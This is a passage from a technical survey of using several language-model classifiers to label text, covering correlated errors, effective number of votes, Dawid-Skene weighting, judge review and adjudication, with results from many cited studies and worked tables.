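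Looking at one kind of text at a time doesn't fix the argument. Among replies that apologise but keep their claim, two classifiers' errors may well be independent. But each classifier may also be wrong on most of those replies, and then adding more classifiers makes the majority vote less accurate. The encyclopedia entry describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Defining the cases more narrowly makes it more plausible that voters' errors are independent, but less plausible that voters are usually right in every kind of case.

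### The effective number of votes

Two classifiers share errors when they get the same texts wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. To measure this, a researcher scores each classifier 1 on every text it gets wrong and 0 on every text it gets right, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the classifiers are wrong on exactly the same texts, and independent errors give a correlation of 0.

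A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation into a number of votes. For k classifiers whose errors have a mean correlation of r across all pairs:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of k independent votes has 1/k of the variance of a single vote. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1) × r, so the average is only as steady as one taken over a smaller number of independent votes. With a mean correlation of 0.391, which comes from the nine-model study below, nine classifiers and two classifiers give:

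9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

2 / (1 + 1 × 0.391) = 1.44

Seven more classifiers therefore add about three-quarters of a vote. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, or 2.56, so no number of classifiers with this correlation would be worth three independent ones.

Shared errors also put a floor under the error rate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models this by giving every text a hidden difficulty that affects all the classifiers. If each is wrong with probability e, and the hidden scores behind their errors have a correlation of c, the error rate of an infinitely large panel is:

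Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classifiers are wrong 20% of the time and c is 0.4, the floor is 9.2%, whereas it would be zero under Condorcet's assumptions.

### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these quantities for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Kohli calls the models judges, but in the main experiments they worked as classifiers. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, they labelled whether the first sentence of a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained some observations.

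Each dataset had labels from 100 people per item, and Kohli used the most common label as the reference. He took 1,000 items from each dataset, a third of them from the items on which people disagreed most. He also tested the models on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. For comparison, he simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error patterns as the models but made their errors independently.

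| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNLI** | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| **SNLI** | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| **AlphaNLI** | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| **RewardBench** | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The vote beat the best model only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. On SNLI it lost by 6.5 points. Removing a model from the MNLI panel raised the vote's accuracy in six of the nine cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

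The nine models gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was right on 90.9% of them. Independent classifiers of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. All nine missed the reference label on 51 items, including 29 on which they gave the same wrong label. On about half of the 51, models chose "contradiction" when people had chosen something else.

Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli's simulation allowed for difficulty by letting each model's error rate vary with human disagreement, and this accounted for 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. This adjustment is rough, since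 a text can be hard for models for reasons that people don't notice.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94 and the vote's accuracy to 69.2%. Adding written rationales to make classifiers more careful may therefore also make their answers more alike.

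Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The mean correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. A few hundred reference labels would be enough to find that difference, which could not be predicted from the company names. Kohli found that the estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 items.

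### Weighting the votes

A plain majority vote counts every classifier equally. The Dawid-Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, weights them by how reliable they seem, without needing reference labels. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess at the true label of each text.
2. Use those guesses to estimate how often each classifier gives each label when the true label is "yes" and when it is "no".
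3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label for every text.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The recalculation in the third step uses Bayes' rule, where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to" and the product runs over all the classifiers:

P(true label is c | all the labels) ∝ P(c) × ∏ⱼ P(classifier j gives its label | true label is c)

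If a classifier answers "yes" far too often, its "no" is much stronger evidence than its "yes", but a majority vote gives both the same weight.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent once the true label is known. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models violate this assumption because they share training data and have similar designs. If three classifiers make the same mistake for the same reason, the method counts it as three pieces of evidence. It may also rate those three as the reliable ones because they agree so often.

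*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) shows that agreement can be a misleading guide to quality. In the study, 11 models sorted 1,000 news stories into four topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 91.3%, but ranked tenth for agreement with the majority. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked first, agreeing with the majority on 97.4% of stories, but was only 86.2% accurate. A method that starts from the majority label would at first rate Grok as more reliable than Gemini.

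In Kohli's study, Dawid-Skene lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI, made almost no difference on SNLI, and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI. Weighting each model by its measured accuracy, which requires reference labels, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. A method that also used the correlations between models gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. If most of the classifiers make the same mistake on a text, adjusting their weights slightly won't change the result.

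### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Nine models are a small sample, but larger studies have found the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on the other, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

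Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more of their wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. So a team can't assume that newer and better classifiers will make more independent errors than the ones Kohli tested. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

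Kim and colleagues' measure differs from Kohli's correlation, which shows whether two models are wrong on the same texts. With yes-or-no labels, two classifiers that are both wrong always give the same label, so only the correlation is informative. With more categories, they can give different wrong labels, and this disagreement reveals some of the texts that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers in place of the reference labels to grade other models. The grader marked mistakes they shared with it as correct, so models that were less accurate than the grader looked better than they were.

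Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied how often every model in a pool is wrong at once. This rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, since the method can't pick a right answer that no model gave. On 330 competition maths problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 (5.2%), so such a method could score at most 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

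The average correlation between pairs does not determine this ceiling. It doesn't determine the accuracy of a vote either. Suppose three classifiers label 100 texts "yes" or "no", each is wrong on 20, and each pair is wrong together on eight. The error correlation is 0.25 for every pair, but the errors could overlap in either of these ways:

| | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Exactly one wrong | None wrong | Majority vote right |
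|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint errors fall on different texts** | 0 | 24 | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| **Joint errors fall on the same texts** | 8 | 0 | 36 | 56 | 92 |

The effective number of votes is 2 in both rows, but the vote is less accurate than a single classifier in one row and much more accurate in the other. The formula is useful as a warning that a panel is worth less than its size suggests, but a team has to score the vote itself to know how accurate it is.

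Chen found that the answer format matters a great deal. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, for every question at least one model was right. When models answered 79 questions from the same set without seeing the options, they all failed on 10. Labelling resembles the multiple-choice version because the codebook lists the possible answers. A large panel will therefore usually include the right answer, sometimes by luck, but identifying it is difficult. In Kohli's MNLI data, at least one model was right on 94.9% of items, but the vote was right on only 72.0%.

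Chen also tested voting directly, using every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on an easy mixture of questions, and 10 points less accurate on harder ones. The models differed in quality, so two weaker ones could outvote a strong one.

Voting worked better among models of similar quality. Chen compared three votes from different models with three samples from the single best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across the different models and 0.80 across the repeated samples, so by the formula above the three votes were worth 1.63 and 1.15 independent votes respectively. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 ways of splitting the samples. On maths problems, where the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage fell to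 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. A second model of about the same quality can therefore add more than another sample from the first.

### Where a consensus beats a single model

Several labelling studies report that a consensus of models does better than a single model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that a majority vote across models raised agreement with human coders by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which labelled harmful election-related posts, found that a vote among three models generally agreed better with a human consensus than single models did. De-Marcos and colleagues say their 11-model vote often rivalled or surpassed the top individual models.

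Much of the conflict with Kohli's results comes from the choice of comparison. The gain of 0.07 is over the average model. Kohli's panel also beat the average of its nine models, which was 67.5% on MNLI, by 4.5 points, but it only matched the best one. In the news test by de-Marcos and colleagues, the average model scored 86.3%, the vote 87.4% and the best model 91.3%. Across their other datasets, the vote's macro-F1 was 0.2 to 2.8 points below the best model's. Kohli makes the same point about an earlier, influential study of panels by Verga and colleagues, which he says compared the panel with the average judge.

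The best model changes from task to task. In Kohli's study, it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench. Voting protects a team against choosing a bad model when it has no reference labels and doesn't know which model is best. With a few hundred reference labels, a team can find a strong model for its own task, and combining that model with weaker ones may lower accuracy.

Not every result fits this explanation. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kamen and Kamen combined ten models to sort 8,660 texts into a hierarchy of topics. They reported an F1 score up to 65% higher than that of the strongest single model. One plausible reason is that wrong votes can scatter when there are many labels to choose from, as with repeated sampling. Kamen and Kamen also aimed to correct "category inflation", and combining the labels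 could remove categories that only one model had added. Neither advantage applies to a single yes-or-no label.

Adding more models doesn't reliably help. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, five models agreed slightly less with the human consensus than three did. For posts containing speculation, a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better than the three-model vote.

### Sending only disagreements to a judge

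Many pipelines accept a label when two classifiers agree and call a judge only when they differ. This saves money, but the judge never sees the texts on which both classifiers made the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models are wrong together, where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and r is their error correlation:

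P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose both classifiers are 80% accurate on a yes-or-no label. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of texts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the figure is 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 10.4%. The rest follows from these numbers:

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 64.0% | 70.4% |
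| **Classifiers disagree** | 32.0% | 19.2% |
| **Both wrong** | 4.0% | 10.4% |
| **Wrong labels among those agreed** | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| **Final accuracy if the judge settles 80% of disagreements correctly** | 89.6% | 85.8% |
| **Final accuracy if the judge is always right** | 96.0% | 89.6% |

The pipeline with correlated classifiers is less accurate than the one with independent classifiers. Even with a perfect judge, it reaches only 89.6%, which the independent pair reaches with a judge that gets one in five disagreements wrong. But the correlated classifiers look better to a team without reference labels, because they agree on 81% of texts instead of 68%.

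When the two classifiers are equally accurate, the final accuracy has a simple form:

final accuracy = classifier accuracy + (judge accuracy on disagreements − 0.5) × share of disagreements

A judge that settles disagreements no better than a coin toss therefore adds nothing. An 80% success rate is also an optimistic assumption, because disputed texts are usually harder than average and the judge may make the same errors as the classifiers.

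Gorbett and colleagues also calculate the share of the more accurate model's errors that disagreement exposes. In the example, this share is 80% if the two models' errors are independent and 48% if their correlation is 0.4. In the second case, more than half of the classifier's errors would never reach the judge.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. Depending on the pair and the dataset, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They then compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the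 formula, joint errors also depend on each model's own error rate, so choosing a less accurate model for variety can cancel the benefit.

Gorbett and colleagues also suggest finding some shared errors without reference labels by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. A labelling team could ask each classifier whether a reply kept its original claim, and separately whether the reply dropped or replaced that claim. If two classifiers both answer "yes" to both questions, they must share an error. In the study, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models give consistent but wrong answers, such as saying that the Berlin Wall reply dropped its claim and did not keep it.

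### Errors that remain among accepted labels

Published pipelines show how this works with real labels. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 to label 2,770 pieces of computer code. A person reviewed cases where the models disagreed or had low confidence. The four tasks became progressively harder:

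| Task | Sent to a person | Errors among labels accepted automatically |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the code JavaScript?** | 0% | 0.9% |
| **Is it for web development?** | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| **Which of five categories does it belong to?** | 33.3% | 8.5% |
| **What new category would describe it?** | 67.2% | 16.4% |

The models disagreed more often on harder tasks, and the labels they agreed on were also less reliable. Disagreement was therefore a sign that a task was hard, but it missed some of the resulting errors. The pipeline would have needed a stricter rule on the harder tasks to keep the same error rate among accepted labels.

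The first row is less impressive than it looks because Yuan and colleagues took ten files from each of 277 programming languages, so a program that always answered "not JavaScript" would be wrong on only about 0.4% of them. The last row is uncertain because the accuracies for accepted and reviewed labels imply about 92% overall, but the study reports 85.5%. The study compares this with 45.2% for the best single model, but the difference is partly due to labels that people corrected, so it doesn't measure what the models' consensus achieved by itself.

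A pipeline can also use one model's confidence to decide which texts to pass to another model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The main task was to choose the better of two responses, and uncertain cases went to GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, the pipeline passed on 31% of 1,610 pairs. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

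On the 3,744 items where JEV was at least 90% confident, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%, so using the more expensive model on those items would not have improved accuracy. On two harder sets of questions, the pipeline had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 to match its accuracy, and saved only a quarter of the cost. JEV's confidence was also a less reliable guide to whether it was right when the wrong response was more elaborately written.

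The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of model. Choosing the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled examples carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Li and colleagues cut that risk to about 5% by allowing for the uncertainty in a small sample.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments of texts against written criteria, a task closer to codebook labelling. When JEV was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been 50.3%. For a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

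Passing uncertain cases from either model to a language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single model, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds with hindsight. More expensive language models repeated the same errors, and using them for the uncertain cases gained at most 1.7 points. Both studies found that routing by confidence does more to reduce cost than to improve accuracy, although they used different tasks and different stronger models. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, also passing on the confident errors would have corrected few of them, because the second model usually made the same mistake.

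A team can find those errors by having a person check some of the accepted labels, as Kasneci and Kasneci did with their sycophancy labels. They changed about 10% of the agreed labels, close to the 9.1% error rate among the unanimous labels in Kohli's study, although the tasks and models were different. Every change added a case of sycophancy, so the uncorrected labels would have made the tutors look less sycophantic than they were.

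## How the judge reviews labels, and when review helps

A person who checks labels that two classifiers agreed on can find errors that both made, but usually has time for only a small sample. A judge model can review every label. It will correct some wrong labels and change some right ones to wrong, so the review is worthwhile only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Both numbers depend partly on what the judge receives and what it may return.

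### Designs for review

In the simplest design, one model labels the text and then reviews its own label. Ahtisham and colleagues tested this self-verification on tutoring transcripts. The model checked its label for a tutor's remark against the codebook's definitions and examples, then kept or revised it. In cross-verification, a different model saw the remark, the codebook, and the first model's label and rationale, then kept or revised the label.

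Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, gave the judge fewer options. Their sentences came from the Luxembourgish Wikipedia, and a program had labelled the names of people, places and organisations in them, mostly by following the articles' links. The judge answered 1 to keep a sentence with its labels or 0 to discard it, and could not correct a label.

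In adjudication, the judge receives several proposed labels. In *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026), Qwen-3 settled disagreements between two other models, using the transcript, the expert guidelines and the two conflicting results. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, the judge selects one of three proposed labels. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge reread the text and write a label that no classifier proposed.

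Classifiers can also discuss their disagreements, as human annotators often do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* includes a framework for this. In the audio diary study, two models each defended their own label, but had instructions to concede if the other's reasoning was better or to propose a combination of both.

| Design | What the reviewing model receives | What it may return |
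|---|---|---|
| **Self-verification** | The text, the codebook and its own label | The same label or a revised one |
| **Cross-verification** | The text, the codebook, and another model's label and rationale | The same label or a revised one |
| **Filtering** | The text and its existing labels | Keep or discard |
| **Choosing among proposals** | The text, and several labels with rationales | One of the proposed labels |
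| **Open adjudication** | The text and several proposed labels | Any label |
| **Discussion** | The text, and the other classifiers' labels and arguments | Its own label, revised or not |

Suppose both classifiers had labelled the Berlin Wall reply "yes". A judge that must choose between their proposals can only return "yes", even if it applies the rule about claims correctly, whereas a verifier or an open adjudicator can return "no". But a verifier or an open adjudicator can also replace a correct label with a wrong one when both classifiers were right, which a judge limited to their proposals cannot do.

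Filtering works for training data, where losing good examples is acceptable, but it can distort a count. Plum and colleagues filtered 74,710 sentences down to 28,866. They compared seven models' judgments with those of two people on 500 sentences. Kappa was 0.66 between the two people and 0.62 between GPT-5 and the answers they settled on. But of the sentences the people had approved, GPT-5 discarded every one containing a name in the "miscellaneous" category, so a count of such names after filtering would be far too low. Gemma 3 discarded all 60 sentences that were correctly labelled as containing no names. It agreed with the people on 177 of the 500 sentences, while a program that discarded everything would have agreed on 318.

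### The condition for a gain

Let a be the classifier's accuracy before review. The correction rate c is the share of wrong labels that the judge puts right, and the damage rate d is the share of right labels that it makes wrong. After the review, the right labels are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got corrected:

final accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Accuracy rises if (1 − a)c is greater than ad. The two are equal when a = c / (c + d), which is the break-even point. For a judge that corrects 40% of wrong labels and damages 5% of right ones, this is 0.40 / 0.45, or 88.9%. On 10,000 replies, the same judge has these effects:

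| Accuracy before review | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels damaged | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 1,600 | 300 | 73.0% |
| **80%** | 800 | 400 | 84.0% |
| **88.9%** | 444 | 444 | 88.9% |
| **95%** | 200 | 475 | 92.3% |

The judge corrects a share of the wrong labels that is eight times the share of right labels it damages. It still lowers the accuracy of the 95% classifier's labels, because that classifier produces 19 right labels for every wrong one. If the label is yes or no, the judge changes 675 of that classifier's labels, and 70% of those changes are mistakes. A researcher who read only the judge's explanations for its corrections could easily miss this.

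The correction rate probably also falls as classifiers improve, because their remaining errors tend to be on hard texts. So a team can't measure the two rates with a weak classifier and assume they will hold for a strong one.

When there are more than two possible labels, the judge can change a wrong label to another wrong one, which doesn't count as a correction. The judge can therefore revise most of the wrong labels and still have a low correction rate.

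A judge could also ignore the proposed label and label the text from scratch, in which case the final accuracy would be the judge's own. To do better than either model alone, the judge has to treat the first label as evidence, keeping it when the text is ambiguous and changing it when the codebook clearly requires a different one. A fair test of review therefore includes the judge's accuracy when it labels the same texts without seeing the classifier's labels.

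The formula also works for a judge that reviews several classifiers. If a is the accuracy of their majority vote, the two rates measure what the judge adds to the vote. The correction rate is hard to estimate when there are few errors. With 300 reference labels and 95% accuracy, only 15 labels are wrong. If the judge corrects six of them, the estimated correction rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 68%.

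### Verification of tutoring labels

Ahtisham and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash label 1,881 tutor remarks from 30 online maths sessions, using a codebook of 11 labels that included praise, hints and revoicing (restating a student's idea). Each model checked its own labels and those of the other two. Mean kappa with the reference labels was 0.32 without verification, 0.64 with self-verification and 0.44 with cross-verification. Agreement improved most for labels that depended on the tutor's intention and least for praise and emotional support, which the models already labelled fairly well.

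This gain is surprisingly large for self-verification, since the model gets no new information about the remark and one might expect it to favour its own first label. The reference labels give some reason for caution about the result.

To create the reference labels, one researcher and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled all the remarks. They disagreed on 501 of them (26.6%). For those, a second person, who did not know which label came from Gemini, chose between the two and picked Gemini's 53.2% of the time. The other 1,380 labels became reference labels without review, so if the researcher and Gemini both made the same mistake, the wrong label counts as correct.

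These figures imply that Gemini's labels from this exercise matched the final reference on about 1,647 remarks, or 88%. Yet in the main experiment, all three models rarely achieved more than a moderate kappa before verification. Mean kappa gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still hard to explain. If the first pass in the main experiment was unusually poor, self-verification may have recovered accuracy that a better first prompt would also have achieved.

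Ahtisham and colleagues acknowledge that using Gemini in this way could have biased the reference towards model labels. They see no evidence of this, because Gemini did not substantially outperform the other models as a classifier. After verification, however, Gemini's mean kappa was the highest they report, at 0.77. GPT's was 0.73, and they say that all three models were above 0.60. If these are the self-verification results, they conflict with the overall mean of 0.64, which would put Claude at about 0.42.

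The results for particular pairs of models are also unclear. Ahtisham and colleagues first report that agreement tended to fall on several labels when Claude checked GPT. In the next subsection, they list the same pair among those that consistently improved agreement on labels involving reasoning, but their discussion again describes the pair as sometimes harmful. They consistently report that Gemini checking Claude helped. It therefore makes sense for a team to test its own pair of models before relying on cross-verification.

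The study doesn't test having a model simply label each remark again, or having the three models vote. Either would have been a natural comparison, since verification uses at least two calls per label. The study shows that a second pass can help a weak first pass, but not that checking a label is the best use of it.

### A separate adjudicator for classroom labels

*Optimizing LLM Annotation of Classroom Discourse through Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2026) followed this up with better reference labels. Expert educators had labelled teachers' utterances in maths lessons, with a kappa above 0.90, and the study used 800 of these utterances, in seven categories. Each model labelled an utterance and verified its own label. A separate adjudicator then examined the verified labels and their justifications and chose the final label.

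The study compared standard models, such as GPT-4.1, with models that reason before answering, such as GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its table gives F1 scores for each model and category, which average out as follows:

| Mean F1 | Single pass | After self-verification | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard models** | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Reasoning models** | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The text of the study gives higher figures than the table, with averages of about 0.60 and 0.61 after adjudication. For revoicing, the text reports 0.52 to 0.54 after adjudication, while the table has 0.30 to 0.35. The table is the safer source because it lists every model separately, and it still shows a gain at each stage.

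The gains are much smaller than in the tutoring study, and a good part of them comes from one category, "keep together", where the standard models' average rose from 0.20 to 0.54. Without that category, their total gain falls from 0.11 to 0.07. The reasoning models gained only 0.02 from self-verification, perhaps because they had already checked the definitions before giving their first label.

This study does include a stronger model working alone. A single pass by the reasoning models scored 0.48, lower than the standard models scored after self-verification. The study reports that adjudication with standard models used about 20% to 25% fewer tokens than adjudication with reasoning models, for nearly the same score. But the study did not test a vote among the labels, so some of the adjudicator's gain could come from pooling several labels.

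Pooling labels by vote can produce gains of this kind without an adjudicator. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a vote across models raised agreement with human coders by 0.07, and a vote across the human coders raised it by 0.08. An adjudicator therefore has to raise agreement more than a vote does to show that its judgment adds anything beyond pooling.

### An adjudicator compared with a vote

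Negi and colleagues made that comparison on a task harder than choosing one label. Their models had to find every opinion in a review and record its parts. In the three-part version, "moules were excellent, lobster ravioli was very salty" becomes (moules, excellent, positive) and (lobster ravioli, salty, negative). The four-part version adds a category, such as food quality, and includes opinions that the writer only implies.

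The study used small open-weight models in three tiers of about 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters, with three classifiers in each tier. The classifier that did best on development data also served as adjudicator, although a model may favour its own proposals. The adjudicator received the review and all three sets of opinions, then wrote a complete final set.

Negi and colleagues compared it with three voting rules, each of which required support from two classifiers. Exact voting kept only opinions that two classifiers had recorded identically. Flexible voting also accepted overlapping wording, and element-wise voting settled each part of an opinion separately. For the medium tier, the largest models, the F1 scores were:

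| Task and reviews | Best single classifier | Best vote | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four parts, restaurants** | 28.41 | 27.31 | 40.53 |
| **Four parts, laptops** | 15.75 | 12.90 | 18.99 |
| **Three parts, restaurants (2014)** | 68.67 | 68.99 | 69.27 |
| **Three parts, restaurants (2015)** | 61.98 | 64.04 | 62.51 |
| **Three parts, restaurants (2016)** | 65.37 | 64.63 | 67.14 |

On four-part labels, the adjudicator beat every vote in every tier. Three wrong or incomplete proposals can each contain something useful, and the adjudicator could combine the useful parts and look for what was missing. In the medium tier, 53% of its four-part opinions copied a proposal exactly, 14% combined parts of different proposals, and 33% contained something that no classifier had proposed. On three-part labels, 94% were copies, so the adjudicator was mostly choosing among existing proposals, as a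 vote does.

The 12-point gain on restaurant reviews came mainly from the categories. The F1 score for the category alone rose from 54.9 to 71.8, while the score for the opinion words rose only from 64.1 to 64.6. Part of the gain may come from how Negi and colleagues tuned the prompts. They used one half of the human-labelled development data for the classifiers' prompts and the other half for the adjudicator's. The whole pipeline could therefore learn the dataset's labelling conventions, including those for categories, from twice as many human labels as any single classifier could. The votes had no such tuning. Tuning one classifier on both halves would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra labels.

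On three-part labels, exact voting was often as good as the adjudicator or better, and it needs no further model call. It won on laptop reviews in the medium tier and on the 2015 restaurant reviews. Its precision was usually high because it dropped anything that only one classifier had recorded. One classifier extracted an opinion about "delivery" from "It arrived so fast and customer service was great", which doesn't contain that word. Flexible voting removed this opinion, but the adjudicator kept it, even though the guidelines allow only words from the text.

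In the 14-billion-parameter tier, the adjudicator made three-part labels worse. On the 2014 restaurant reviews, it scored 61.65, compared with 63.42 for the best classifier and 66.02 for exact voting. Negi and colleagues then kept the same proposals but replaced the adjudicator, Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a smaller model that reasons before it answers, and the score rose to 66.46. They suggest that reasoning mattered more than size, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

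The same Qwen3-14B adjudicator raised F1 for four-part labels on restaurant reviews from 22.92, the score of the best classifier in its tier, to 29.98. The formula for review applies only loosely here because F1 is not accuracy, but the result fits it. When most of the proposed labels are wrong, even a mediocre judge has many errors to correct and few correct labels to change by mistake.

### Judge review at a bank

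MAFA is a system JPMorgan Chase uses to sort customers' messages. Its first version, described in *MAFA* (Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem, 2025), uses four classifiers to match each message to questions from the bank's list of 533 frequently asked questions. Some classifiers also read the answers, and some use a numerical measure of similarity to narrow down the candidate questions. The judge receives the message, the candidates with their scores and reasons, labelled examples, and the full questions and answers. It returns five candidates, each with a new score from 0 to 100 and an explanation. If the judge fails to respond, the system ranks the candidates by their average scores.

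The right question came first 35.5% of the time with the judge, 27.5% without it, and 27.0% with the best single classifier alone. Combining four classifiers therefore added only 0.5 percentage points, and the judge added another 8. On a public set of financial questions, the pipeline scored 53.2% without the judge, slightly below the best single classifier's 54.5%, and 61.2% with the judge. The classifiers and the judge all used GPT-4o, so the judge was not a stronger model.

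In a second paper, also called *MAFA*, Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem describe a later version that labels what a customer wants to do. Here combining the classifiers did help:

| Accuracy of the first choice | One classifier | Four classifiers, pooled | Four classifiers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank's own messages** | 69.9% | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| **Banking77** | 76.8% | 82.9% | 85.6% |
| **CLINIC-150** | 83.8% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

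The table leaves out the component that expands short messages before classification, and without it the judge adds 3.2 points on the bank's own messages. Hegazy and colleagues credit the judge with 5.7 points, but they compare the full system, at 83.7%, with four pooled classifiers that lack both the judge and that component. The judge's contribution falls to 1.3 points on CLINIC-150, where the pooled labels were already the most accurate. The other three classifiers contributed more than the judge on all three datasets.

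These tests are among the best evidence for using a judge, because they compare it with pooling and repeat each run ten times. They don't show how well one classifier would have done with the same number of calls, or a stronger model on its own. The reported 86% agreement with human annotators in daily use is less informative about the judge because it covers the whole system.

### Discussion between classifiers

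In *SCALE* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), two GPT-4o classifiers played the role of social scientists and independently labelled texts in batches of 20. When their labels differed, they commented on each other's reasoning and revised their labels for up to three rounds. They then proposed changes to the codebook and used the new version for the next batch.

Leaving out the discussion lowered average accuracy by 14.2%. The effect is large, but the datasets had only 40 to 200 texts, and on the smallest one a single label changes accuracy by 2.5 points. Two classifiers also have no majority when they disagree, so discussion could not be compared with a majority vote between them. Adding self-consistency to the pipeline raised its average accuracy from 0.72 to 0.74.

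Zhao and colleagues also let a human expert join in. On 60 texts about cancer, accuracy at identifying the narrator's perspective rose from 0.77 to 0.97 when the expert could direct both the discussion and the changes to the codebook. In this mode the classifiers had to follow all of the expert's instructions, so the score partly measures the expert's knowledge.

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, discussion did much worse. The study compared four designs on three text tasks with detailed guidelines. It counted a label as right if at least two of five human annotators had chosen it.

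| Design | Accuracy | Cost relative to one classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **One classifier with step-by-step reasoning** | 66.7% | 1.0 |
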